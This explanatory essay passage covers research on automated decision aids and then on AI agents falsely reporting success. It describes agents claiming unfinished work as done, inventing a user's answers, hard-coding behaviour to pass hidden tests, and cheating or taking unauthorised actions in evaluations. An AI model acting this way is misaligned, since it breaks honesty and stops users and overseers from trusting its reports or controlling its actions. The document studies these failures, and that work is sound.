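Sarter's group did not conclude that commands are always worse. A pilot on the edge of a stall may have no time to reason from a diagnosis, and acting at once may be worth the risk of sometimes acting wrongly. They thought a status display might be more effective where a wrong action would have very serious consequences, or where there is time to think. Most contract review and much of medicine meet both conditions.

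*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) found the same difference between information and advice in a military simulation, where 18 people decided which friendly unit should engage which enemy target. Some versions of the automated aid organised the information, and others recommended or ranked the choices. When the aid was usually right, its occasional errors reduced people's accuracy more if it gave recommendations. When it was wrong more often, its errors reduced accuracy in either form. A more reliable recommending tool therefore makes fewer errors, but each one can do more harm.

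### How a recommendation changes what people look at

Wrong advice may do harm because people obey it without thinking. An experiment on flight planning suggests that it can also do harm in a less obvious way. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, a computer for rerouting flights around bad weather. Ten of them drew each new route themselves by clicking from one navigation point to the next, while the computer worked out fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The remaining ten could use both methods, and the computer also proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem.

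In one of the four cases, the computer treated the weather forecast as certain and so proposed a risky eastern route between two severe Texas thunderstorms that might have grown together. One of the ten pilots who drew routes by hand chose that route, as did three of the ten who could request a route and four of the ten who received the proposal automatically. With groups this small, the difference between one and four could easily be due to chance.

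The pilots thought aloud as they worked, and their remarks are more informative than the totals. Nine of the ten who received the automatic proposal worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of those who drew by hand and three of those who could request a route. The group that received the proposal was hardly accepting it blindly, but several of its pilots worked out a western route, rejected it only because moderate turbulence was forecast near its end, and returned to the computer's route, which they had not examined as strictly. One told the researchers afterwards that he preferred the western route.

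In an easier case, the screen affected what pilots looked at. Pilots who drew routes by hand had to choose one leg at a time, so they zoomed in on the point where the shortest route turned close to a storm. They then began to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong, and six of the ten chose a route farther from the storm. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 18 took its route, which passed closer to the storm, usually after looking only at the national map. Both routes were reasonable. Layton and colleagues had not predicted the difference, even though they had designed the study to look for such effects. They concluded that the label "overreliance" is too shallow to guide designers, who need to know what each screen leads people to look at in a particular case.

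Drawing by hand did not guarantee safety either. The pilot who chose the eastern route unaided made a series of local choices that each looked sensible and led away from the nearest storm, but never compared going east with going west.

Layton and colleagues suggested that the computer should show the best route of each kind, such as one north of the storm and one south, so that the pilot has to compare them. They warned that people might then fixate on the routes offered and miss a better one. A contract tool could similarly set out the best case for accepting six months and the best case for holding out for twelve.

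### Eighteen experiments combined

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments of this kind, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The researchers could not put a number on how much automation an aid involved, so they ranked the aids within each experiment from least to most automated, with working by hand at zero. They then ranked performance under each aid, giving two aids the same rank when the experiment had found no statistically significant difference between them.

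To compare the two rankings, they used Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to +1. It takes every pair of conditions and asks whether the one with more automation also had the better result:

**τ = (C − D) / √(A × P)**

C is the number of pairs in which more automation went with better performance, and D is the number in which it went with worse. A is the number of pairs that differ in automation, and P is the number that differ in performance. Suppose an experiment compares three aids with different levels of automation, and the most automated one beats the other two, which perform equally well. Then C is 2, D is 0, A is 3 and P is 2, so τ = 2/√6, or about 0.82. Tau would be the same whether the best aid saved one second or one minute, because it measures how consistently performance rises or falls with automation, not by how much.

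Averaged across the experiments, the results were as follows.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.509 |
| Performance when people must return to manual work | 9 | −0.337 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.242 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.294 |

In the meta-analysis, more automation tended to improve results while it worked, and to worsen them when it failed and people had to take over. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls. Earlier work had suggested that a medium degree of automation might be best, but the meta-analysis found no degree below which automation brought its benefits without worsening results after a failure.

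It did find a point at which the harm from more automation seemed to increase sharply. Six experiments compared aids that analysed information with aids that selected an action, which is roughly the difference between showing evidence and making a recommendation. In these experiments, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for the return to manual work. The researchers' explanation was that people stay aware of the situation when they choose actions themselves, and that they need this awareness when the aid fails.

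The −0.90 is striking, but it rests on limited evidence. Only two of the six experiments measured a return to manual work. Both came from the same Berlin group and used student participants, and one used the simulated life-support system of Manzey and colleagues. Designers plausibly have reason to be careful at this boundary, but the meta-analysis does not establish it as a general rule.

### Whether professionals show the pattern

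Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubt that the pattern applies to skilled work at all. Their scepticism grew out of control-room simulator studies going back to 1997, which they list in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018). In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Two of those four used military staff, one on a task outside their expertise and the other on an imagined future task that only partly matched it. That leaves one experiment with air-traffic controllers and one, the icing study, with airline pilots.

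The table shows what the meta-analysis recorded for these four, together with one of Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiments. Positive numbers mean more automation went with better performance or awareness.

| Participants | Routine performance | Return to manual work | Awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military staff outside their expertise | −0.82 | not measured | 0 |
| Military staff on a futuristic task | 0 | not measured | 0 |
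| Air-traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots in icing | +1 | not measured | not measured |
| Licensed nuclear operators | 0 | not measured | +1 |

The nuclear operators worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces an entire control room, using operating procedures automated to four different degrees. More automation made no difference to their performance or workload. Their awareness of the situation was much better with more automation, although it had been predicted to get worse. Jamieson and Skraaning add that the pattern in the meta-analysis would presumably look stronger without the professionals, which suggests that the pattern describes students a few hours into learning a laboratory task.

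Jamieson and Skraaning also object to ranking automation by level. Several airlines told their pilots to think in fixed levels of automation but later dropped the policy, because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight-management computer on and off independently, and the combinations can't be ranked. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone in the room found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. Jamieson and Skraaning suspect that decades of weak predictions are due more to a faulty concept than to a shortage of data. Designers of a highly automated plant need answers to other questions, such as whether a crew should deal with one automatic agent or many, and which crew member should communicate with them.

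Jamieson and Skraaning then tested the prediction formally in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, a group that included three of the meta-analysis's four authors, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They argued that features of the simulation, the measures and the results limited what the nuclear experiment could show. Jamieson and Skraaning answered the group's five criticisms in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their own sceptical conclusion.

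Their objection seriously weakens the claim that the effect is general. Balfe's railway experiment, reported in *Impact of Automation*, supports the objection. Workload fell as automation increased, in both normal and disrupted running, and performance varied least between participants at the highest level of automation. But the experiment disrupted the trains and did not test what happens when the automation fails. The table has a similar gap, since only the controllers' experiment measured what professionals do when they have to take over. The awareness column may include cases in which people followed wrong advice from an aid that was still running, but the meta-analysis combined such cases with other signs of lost awareness. The icing study measured the effect of wrong advice on professional pilots directly and found large losses in performance. For anyone deciding whether a tool should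 show evidence or recommendations, that study is a better guide than the averages on either side of the dispute.

### Evidence without a recommendation

Wrong advice is also the more relevant failure for language models. When a model stops working, the lawyer notices and goes back to reading the contract. A model that fluently recommends and justifies a six-month fallback that the company's file forbids is much closer to the icing display that put the ice in the wrong place. The analogy is imperfect because lawyers have hours to decide, not seconds, and because a contract gives no warning like the shaking airframe a pilot could feel.

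Language models also make it harder to separate evidence from advice. "Clause 14 leaves the company dangerously exposed" is formally an analysis, but it strongly implies what the lawyer should do. So does a list of six risks with no offsetting benefits. A designer who wants a tool to give only evidence therefore has to remove the line marked "recommendation" and also control the wording and order of the rest of the output.

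In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches more directly by having people make investment decisions with two AI assistants. One made recommendations, and the other asked for the person's reasoning and built on it. The second assistant fitted better into people's thinking and led to slightly better outcomes, but the recommendations took less effort to use and gave people more new ideas.

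Tim Miller, a computer scientist in Australia, argued for something similar in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). In Miller's view, explaining a recommendation mostly invites people to accept or reject that one answer. Miller proposed "evaluative AI", in which the expert chooses the hypotheses and the tool supplies evidence for and against each. A lawyer could propose "six months is an acceptable fallback", and the tool would list similar deals that ended well as evidence for it, and the supplier's record of failures and the note in the company's file as evidence against it. The tool would do the same for a second hypothesis, such as "refuse anything below twelve".

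Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Towards the New XAI*. People who received evidence for and against their hypotheses decided more accurately, and followed wrong output less often, than people who received a recommendation. They also did better than people who saw the AI's explanation but not its answer. However, underreliance rose slightly, because people without a recommendation sometimes missed the benefit of a correct one. Miller both proposed the idea and helped test it, so independent replication would be useful.

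Leaving out the recommendation may also help people learn. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, asked people to make decisions about nutrition with simulated AI advice. A recommendation with an explanation improved people's decisions, but they learned nothing they could use later, even when they had to choose before seeing the advice. People who saw only the explanation and had to reach the answer themselves made better decisions and learned.

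None of these experiments followed experts using a language model on their own professional cases. An experienced lawyer may learn little about liability clauses from a tool's explanation, or may already weigh evidence well enough that a recommendation does little harm. But like the icing study, the experiments show that people who have to take the last step themselves use the information differently from people who are given the answer.

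### What showing only the evidence costs

The obvious drawback is more work for the expert. In the flight-planning experiment, the pilots who drew their own routes had to search a very large number of possibilities, and some searched badly. In one case, the better route lay north of a storm, but four of the ten pilots went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3 per cent more fuel. Three pilots in the group had never opened the wind map, which was always one click away and would have shown them strong headwinds to the south. In the hardest case, two pilots each made six attempts at a route before choosing one, and another flew all the way round the eastern side of the weather, burning 24 per cent more fuel than necessary. Layton and colleagues observe that people given access to more data will not necessarily use it at the right moment.

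Evidence also takes up the expert's attention, and people stop reading warnings when too many are pointless. Hospitals learned this from prescribing software, which warns doctors about allergies and drug interactions without choosing the treatment. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed studies in which doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of the alerts. Many of those overrides were sensible. Sarter's group faced a similar limit in the cockpit, where pilots already had a lot to look at. They put a strip of light around the affected instrument to draw pilots' attention to it, and tested vibrations as a way to warn of ice without adding anything to the screen.

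A harder problem is that a person or a tool has to select the evidence. Even a summary with no advice may determine the expert's conclusion by what it leaves out, as when the contract tool misses the schedule on lost data.

*A Framework to Assess Clinical Safety and Hallucination Rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports how often this happens in medical notes. Clinicians compared notes written by a language model with transcripts of the consultations they summarised. Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47 per cent) contained something the transcript did not support. Of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, 1,712 (3.45 per cent) held relevant information the notes left out. The clinicians rated 84 of the fabrications and 286 of the omissions as major, meaning they could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

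A fabrication was therefore much more likely to be serious than an omission, but serious omissions outnumbered serious fabrications by more than three to one. The model was GPT-4, which is now outdated, and its error rates varied a good deal with its instructions, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current products. Omissions are still harder to catch, however. A doctor who remembers the consultation may notice an invented symptom on the page, but nothing on the page shows that a symptom is missing, so a doctor who was not in the room has no reason to look for it.

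Designers can reduce this risk by showing experts what the tool left out as well as the evidence it selected. The contract tool could list every section and schedule in the file beside its list of clauses, and mark whether it extracted something from each one, read it without extracting anything, or did not open it. The software should use its log of opened files to identify the unopened ones, because the model's output may list everything as read even when it wasn't. A lawyer who sees "Schedule 4: nothing extracted" can open the schedule and read it in a minute or two.

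## Why tools report success they have not achieved, and how often

A contract tool makes a false completion report when it lists a schedule as read without opening the file. When researchers compare AI agents' reports with what the agents did, most of the errors they find overstate the agents' success. The most likely reason is how developers train the models.

### How training rewards looking finished

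Developers first train a language model to predict text, which gives it most of its knowledge, then use reinforcement learning to make it better at tasks. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training makes whatever scored well more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or a program that runs tests. This training can lead to a false report of "review complete" in four steps.

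1. Developers want good work, but they can reward only what the grader can see. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want.
2. The quality of the proxy depends on the task. A program can check a sorted list perfectly. A grader with five minutes and a forty-page contract can see whether the review looks thorough, but not whether it missed a schedule.
3. If the grader cannot see a gap, an attempt that skips the hardest part and reports success scores about as well as a complete one, and better than one that admits the gap. Training then makes skipping and claiming more likely.
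4. The habit carries over into use. The lawyer's request resembles the tasks in training, and the lawyer, like the grader, sees mainly the report.

### A guess earns more than "I don't know"

The same incentive is easiest to calculate for a single answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30 per cent chance of being right therefore scores 0.3 points on average if it guesses and 0 if it answers "I don't know". Guessing never scores worse than "I don't know", however weak the evidence for the guess.

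Kalai and colleagues proposed that tests state a confidence threshold, t, and take away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. The same guess now earns 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points, so "I don't know" is much the better answer. An answer held with 80 per cent confidence still earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 and is worth giving. In general, a model with confidence p gains by answering only if

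**p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0, which is the same as p > t**

With this penalty, a model therefore scores best by answering when its confidence is above the threshold and abstaining when it is below. Kalai and colleagues wanted this scoring in the main tests that developers compete on, because a few special tests for honesty would not outweigh the many that reward guessing. They identify an incentive but do not measure how much of any model's guessing it causes. They trace other errors to the first stage of training, in which some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, appear too rarely for a model to learn.

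### From a guess to a completion report

An agent can also score higher by reporting unfinished work as finished if the grader often misses what was left out. Suppose an agent has done nine parts of a ten-part task, and the grader notices a missing part 40 per cent of the time. Work that looks complete earns 1 point, and work with a gap the grader notices earns 0. Reporting the task as finished then earns 0.6 points on average, which is more than an honest report earns if naming the missing part gets half a point.

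A developer can change this by checking better, giving more credit for an admitted gap, or punishing a false report when the grader catches one. With a penalty of one point, the false report in the example earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, well below what an honest report earns. But the penalty has to be larger on tasks that are harder to check, because the grader catches fewer false reports. If the grader notices only one missing part in ten, a false report with the same penalty earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the penalty would have to exceed four points for an honest report to score higher.

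Using language models as graders makes the problem worse, because confident wording sways them. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found that AI judges took an agent's confident closing message as evidence that the task was done. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learned to exploit this weakness during training. The model, Qwen-AgentWorld, predicts how software will respond to an agent, and it learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions. This raised its scores from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate.

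### Greenblatt's account of apparent-success-seeking

The term "apparent-success-seeking" comes from Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote in April 2026, mainly about Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large, loosely specified tasks, the models often stopped early and claimed to have finished. Their reports listed at length what they had done, sometimes with check marks, and omitted or played down the rest. They tended to skip the trickier parts, where nobody could tell at a glance whether the work was complete.

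In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a style that would let users interrupt it at various points. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones. It added no interruptions and tested nothing. The existing tests still passed because they ran the old code. The report called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for backward compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether the model had done the conversion, it said it had not. In another case, a script for setting up new computers printed errors showing that it had failed, but the model reported that the job was done.

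Simple remedies helped only partly. Greenblatt set up the software so that the model could not stop until it had typed a sentence saying it had worked through a checklist. The model sometimes typed the sentence without working through the checklist, and at other times cited time limits that did not exist.

Greenblatt suspects that the main cause is poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning. If skipping an awkward part and keeping quiet about it often scored well, a model would learn to do both. He does not think the models are sabotaging anyone's work. Their behaviour looked to him more like a jumble of habits rewarded in training than the pursuit of a hidden goal. He had not seen an Anthropic model tell a direct and obviously deliberate lie, and the models usually described the gaps accurately once he asked. However, a model that can describe a gap when asked could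 have included it in its report.

Greenblatt's account is a good guide to what false reports look like, but it is poor evidence of how common they are. He states most of its limits himself. It rests on one person's experience, with no count of how often each problem occurred. He gives models unusually hard tasks, many of them difficult to check, and often lets groups of agents run for long periods without supervision. He expects far fewer problems when a programmer works closely with an agent on ordinary software. He also could not always tell whether a model had misreported its work or had failed to understand it.

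### False reports in real coding sessions

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research lab Transluce measured how often coding agents oversold their work in about 8,600 real sessions with users. Some sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection of logs from developers who agreed to share them, and the rest came from Transluce's own staff. Transluce counted a session as overselling if the agent's messages would lead a reasonable user to think that the work was more complete, or better checked, than the evidence in the session showed. An accurate statement, such as "I did not run the tests", also had to have been easy to make.

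| Sessions | Number judged | Any overselling | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public (SWE-chat) | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |

A case was severe if it was blatant or had serious consequences, such as putting untested code into a live product. In one severe case, a planning tool was supposed to interview the user, but a fault returned an empty reply to each of its sixteen questions. The agent invented all sixteen answers, saved them as the user's decisions and presented a summary to the user, who then asked where the answers had come from. In a milder case, which Transluce considered borderline, the agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although the page was behind a login that the agent could not get past. The claim was plausible because the agent had written the link and put the new version online, but it had never seen the page.

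Transluce's 34.7 per cent includes sessions in which the agent later corrected itself, and sessions in which the main task succeeded and the false claim concerned something minor, so it is not a failure rate. An AI model made the judgements, though a second model had to argue against every severe verdict before it was accepted.

Yang and colleagues found a similar rate when they checked reports from the same collection by hand. They drew 500 SWE-chat sessions at random and took one work report from each where they could, which gave them 435 reports. One researcher compared each report with the record of what the agent had done, and another verified the result. Of the 435 reports, 162, or 37 per cent, contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or did not support. A report counted only if it claimed something beyond the evidence, so a missing test alone was not enough.

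Two different methods therefore put the rate in this collection at somewhat over a third. The rate in Transluce's own sessions is much lower, so that figure is a poor guide to other workplaces. The two groups differ in their users, their tasks and probably their instructions to the agents, and nobody has separated the effects of these differences. A firm that wants to know its rate has to sample its own sessions.

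Yang and colleagues also studied 339 false or unsupported claims that agents admitted to after users challenged them. Of these, 69 per cent overstated the success of the task. The others misreported what the agent had observed, cited evidence that did not apply, or gave a faulty technical explanation. In one case, an agent said it had repaired a database so that the necessary tables would exist when the program started. It had added a new routine, but the routine discarded every instruction it was meant to run because each one began with a comment. The user found out after restarting the server and getting the same errors.

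Sorting out such a case took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of the agent's working time, not counting any time the user spent reading, testing and thinking between messages.

Both studies describe developers who used agents between January and April 2026. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period, with 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026. It identifies 16,118 moments when a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work. In 23 per cent of them, the agent had misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early. Counting only these moments misses every false report that the developer believed.

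From February 2025 to April 2026, such breakdowns became rarer overall, but false reports made up a growing share of them as the share involving wrong diagnoses and faulty code shrank. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards working code and completed tasks, which graders can measure, more than honest reporting, which graders mostly cannot measure. The trend fits that explanation but does not prove it. Because the total number of breakdowns fell, false reports may not have become more common, and the increase in their share was not statistically clear within either of the two kinds of coding tool that Tang and colleagues examined.

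### When an agent works to the test

A proxy can also mislead when it is accurate. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents, running on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in GitHub's Copilot, to rebuild an interactive data table in a different programming framework. They told the agents to build a library, a set of parts that other programmers could reuse, and not a one-off demonstration page. The 222 hidden tests checked whether the new table behaved like the original, but they could only run on a page that displayed the new table.

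Each agent did the task nine times. In six of the 18 runs, the agents had no access to the tests and delivered real but incomplete libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests. In the other 12 runs, they could run the tests as often as they liked and see the names of those that failed, but not the tests' code. Eleven of those runs produced libraries that passed 221 or 222 tests. In the twelfth, the agent never ran the tests, and its library passed 161.

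The scores were near-perfect, but in seven of the 12 runs the agent had written at least part of the table's behaviour directly into the demonstration page, leaving the matching part of the library unused or missing. Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling the unused code. When they switched off the library's column-resizing code in one run, all 29 resizing tests still passed. In a run where the page used the library, the same change made 12 of the 29 fail.

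The agents did not mention this in their final reports. One agent listed sorting, selection and resizing as parts of a complete library, although the working versions of all three were in the demonstration page. Another reported reusable table components, although it had written everything into a single 1,758-line file and produced no library. In half of the runs with tests, the instructions explicitly described the tests as an aid and not the goal. GPT-5.5 still treated the tests as the goal in two of its three runs with that warning, and Opus 4.7 did so in none. This evidence covers one task and two agents, so Ma and colleagues leave open how common the behaviour is. The case shows buyers that a report can be false as a whole even if it correctly states that "222 tests passed".

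Agents sometimes break the rules of a task to get a good score. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, found that on its longest tasks, which would take a person many hours, agents had cheated in at least 16 per cent of the runs that at first looked successful (*Progress Report*, 2026). A buyer who judged the agents by their apparent success rate would have overestimated them. METR also found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or unauthorised actions to complete them or appear to complete them. But it knew of no case outside artificial tests in which an agent had done something extreme to gain lasting power, which supports Greenblatt's view that the models are not pursuing a hidden plan.

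*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports similar behaviour in security tests where a model has to find a hidden string of characters by hacking a simulated system within set rules. Every model the institute examined tried to cheat some of the time, for instance by searching the internet for the solution. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others, which suggests that the details of training matter more than capability. When the institute asked the models afterwards what they had done, they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, since they often described the forbidden action as allowed.

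These figures measure rule-breaking in tests, many of them deliberately hard, so they do not show how often tools falsely report success in ordinary work. They matter to a buyer because a tool's advertised success rate usually comes from such tests. AISI reads the test records by hand before it publishes a result, but a vendor may not.

### Tasks outside software engineering

Measuring false reports requires an independent record of whether the work succeeded. Software tests provide one, and so does AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks in simulated personal apps, where a program can inspect the apps' databases to see what the agent changed. Advani used AppWorld and found that, among agents that signalled when they were finished, the agent claimed success in 76 per cent of failures. Easier tasks had higher rates of false success, because agents declared them complete after little exploration.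 In a separate set of simulated customer-service tasks, a model that reasons at length before answering had the highest rate of all, 79 per cent. The model tended to use its reasoning to justify the claim of completion rather than to check it.

*RUIBench* (2026) ran a physical version of the same test, in which coding agents controlled a robot and received camera images of the results. Anthropic's Claude Code claimed completion in 82 per cent of its failed attempts and OpenAI's Codex in 71 per cent. The researchers then gave a fresh AI judge only the final images that the agent had received. The judge recognised the failure in 70 per cent of Claude Code's false claims and 81 per cent of Codex's. In most of these cases, the agents already had enough evidence to recognise the failure, and they had usually claimed completion without taking another look.

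*CodeActionBench* (2026), another robot test, found much lower rates of false success reports, between 15 and 34 per cent of failed attempts. The researchers asked agents to end each attempt by stating whether they had succeeded, and the agents could falsely report failure about as easily as success. They rarely underrated themselves, correctly reporting 120 of their 126 successes across three set-ups.

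These figures can be compared with those from two studies of software. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, gave nine recent models chains of programming requests, each with a budget of several hours. In 52 per cent of the failed steps, the model reported the work as complete and named no shortcoming. *Failure as a Process* (2026) counted only cases where the agent backed its claim with fake evidence, and found them in 26 per cent of failed runs. Agents began faking evidence when they could no longer recover from their earlier mistakes.

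| Task | Share of failures reported as successes |
|---|---|
| Controlling a robot, Claude Code | 82% |
| Everyday tasks in simulated apps | 76% |
| Controlling a robot, Codex | 71% |
| Programming requests lasting hours | 52% |
| Handling objects with a robot, three set-ups | 15%, 27% and 34% |
| Command-line programming, fake evidence only | 26% |

The definitions differ too much for readers to rank the agents from the table. In the robot-handling test, some attempts ended before the agent made any claim, which lowers that test's figures. The figure for simulated apps leaves out agents that give no signal of completion. Even so, a buyer with no measurements for a particular tool could reasonably start by assuming that it will report about half of its failures as successes.

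False reports of success are harder to measure in contract review and diagnosis, because no database shows whether the work was complete. Experts first have to redo the work and agree on the answer. Developers had the same difficulty grading the models' attempts during training, which gives some reason to expect less accurate reports in these fields.

### How many "done" messages are false

A lawyer sees a series of "review complete" messages, without knowing which reviews failed, and needs to know how many of the messages are false. That depends on how often the tool fails and how often it reports a failure as a success.

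Suppose a lawyer gives a tool 100 tasks, and it finishes 80 and reports all 80 as done. It fails at the other 20 but reports half of those as done too. The lawyer receives 90 "done" messages, of which 10 are false, or 1 in 9. If the tool finishes only 50 of the 100 tasks and still misreports half its failures, the lawyer receives 75 "done" messages, of which 25 are false, or 1 in 3. The share of false messages rises because the tool fails more often, even though it misreports the same share of its failures.

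If s is the share of tasks the tool finishes and q is the share of failures it reports as done, then

**share of "done" messages that are false = (1 − s) × q / (s + (1 − s) × q)**

| Tasks finished | 15% of failures reported as done | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.8% | 2.6% | 4.0% |
| 80% | 3.6% | 11.1% | 16.7% |
| 50% | 13.0% | 33.3% | 44.4% |
| 20% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 76.2% |

The three set-ups in *CodeActionBench* show the effect with real counts. Each made 75 attempts.

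| Set-up | Successes | Failures | False claims of success | Share of success claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55 | 20 | 3 | 3 of 57 (5%) |
| Second | 37 | 38 | 13 | 13 of 49 (27%) |
| Third | 34 | 41 | 11 | 11 of 41 (27%) |

The third set-up reported 27 per cent of its failures as successes, compared with 34 per cent for the second. But the third failed more often, so claims of success from the two set-ups were equally likely to be false.

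A tool's average success rate can therefore mislead a lawyer about a particular job. If a tool finishes 95 per cent of routine supply contracts and 50 per cent of complicated financing agreements, and reports half its failures on each as successes, then the same "review complete" message is false about once in 39 times for the supply contracts and once in three for the financing agreements.

Small failure rates also add up over a long job. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested ten current coding agents on 280 chains of 20 requests, each request building on the agent's earlier work. The agents completed about 95 per cent of individual requests. If failures were independent, they would complete all 20 requests in 36 per cent of chains (0.95 to the power of 20). They did so in 39 per cent. The agents were not told about their failures, and requests that followed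 an unnoticed failure failed about twice as often as requests that built on sound code. Someone who accepts each "done" and moves straight to the next request is likely to be building on a mistake before the job is over.

### Mistakes, habits and newer models

Some false reports come from agents that don't know they have failed, rather than from training incentives. Cuadron and Gupta found that agents submitted work once their own tests passed, but those tests barely reduced the chance of a mistake. When asked whether a finished piece of code was correct, the agents were right 53 per cent of the time, little better than guessing.

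Ignorance cannot explain all of these false reports either. Transluce counted only cases in which the agent could easily have given an accurate report, and the robots' cameras had usually recorded the failure. Greenblatt's models often described what was missing as soon as he asked. When a report turns out to be false, a buyer can run a similar rough test by asking the tool whether it completed every part of the instructions. A correct answer shows that the report could have been accurate, while a wrong one could mean either that the tool was unable to find its mistake or that it is repeating a false claim. The remedy depends on the cause, because more capable models should make fewer honest mistakes, but false reporting that training rewards may last until developers change the rewards.

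Serious cases are also rare, at 1.8 per cent of the public sessions and 0.1 per cent of Transluce's own. Most of the breakdowns Tang and colleagues collected wasted some of the developer's time and reduced their trust, but did no lasting damage. However, developers were reading the results and objecting to them, and 91 per cent of the visibly solved problems needed such an objection. The same rate of false reports could do more harm where nobody is checking as closely, or where a mistake in a contract is not discovered for years.

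Newer models fail less often. In the 20-request chains, Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, ended with fully working code 39 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for Opus 5, released in July, and 67 per cent for Opus 5.5, released in September. Fewer failures mean fewer false reports, even if models misreport the same share of their failures. It is less clear whether that share is falling. Among Transluce's public sessions, the rate of overselling ranged from 62 per cent with the small Claude Haiku 4.5 to 17 per cent with Opus 4.7. But only 37 sessions used Haiku 4.5 and 46 used Opus 4.7, and people gave the models different tasks, so Transluce warns against comparing them.

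In April 2026 Greenblatt estimated a chance of about 70 per cent that, within a year, the problems he described would be greatly reduced or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models. He gave a 45 per cent chance that they would be almost entirely gone. Both forecasts are for tasks as hard for future models as his were for Opus 4.6. He was more confident that models would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling their work.

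Developers' own assessments have been more positive. Developers report their tests of a new model in a system card, and in the one for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the model its best-aligned so far by a significant margin. Greenblatt was sceptical, because the cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had also been favourable and did not match his experience of using those models. He pointed out that Mythos Preview still cheated on about 20 per cent of impossible tasks after clear instructions not to, much as earlier models had. An accurate card can still mislead someone buying a tool for difficult work, because developers test many ordinary tasks and can improve their published scores without improving behaviour elsewhere.

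In independent tests published in November 2026, Zeng and colleagues found that models still reported about half of their failed steps as complete. The models included Opus 5.5, then two months old. Near-elimination of false success reports by April 2027 therefore looks unlikely, at least on long and difficult tasks, though a large reduction is still possible. Greenblatt himself expected the problem to last longest where experts often disagree and checking the work is nearly as hard as doing it. Deciding whether six months' fees is an acceptable fallback is that kind of work, unlike confirming that a tool opened every schedule.

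## Making the tool's work cheap to check

A lawyer who wants to know whether "review complete" is true can redo the whole review, but that uses up the time the company hoped to save. A tool's value therefore depends on how long its work takes to check as well as how often it is wrong.

### What a check costs

Suppose a lawyer takes 60 minutes to review a contract, and the tool gets 15 per cent of its reviews wrong. The lawyer checks every review, catches every error, and redoes the wrong reviews from the start. If each check takes 20 minutes, the lawyer spends an average of 20 + 0.15 × 60 = 29 minutes per contract, less than half the time needed without the tool. If each check takes 50 minutes, the average is 50 + 9 = 59 minutes, and the tool saves one minute.

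Call the checking time v, the tool's error rate e and the time to do the job by hand T. The tool saves time only if

**v + e × T < T, which is the same as v < (1 − e) × T**

In the example, a check has to take less than 51 minutes. The table shows the average cost in minutes for other combinations.

| Tool's error rate | 5-minute check | 20-minute check | 50-minute check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23 | 38 | 68 |
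| 15% | 14 | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 8 | 23 | 53 |

Cutting the error rate from 15 to 5 per cent saves six minutes per review, while cutting checking time from 50 minutes to 20 saves 30. A firm may therefore gain more by changing what its current tool gives reviewers than by waiting for a better model.

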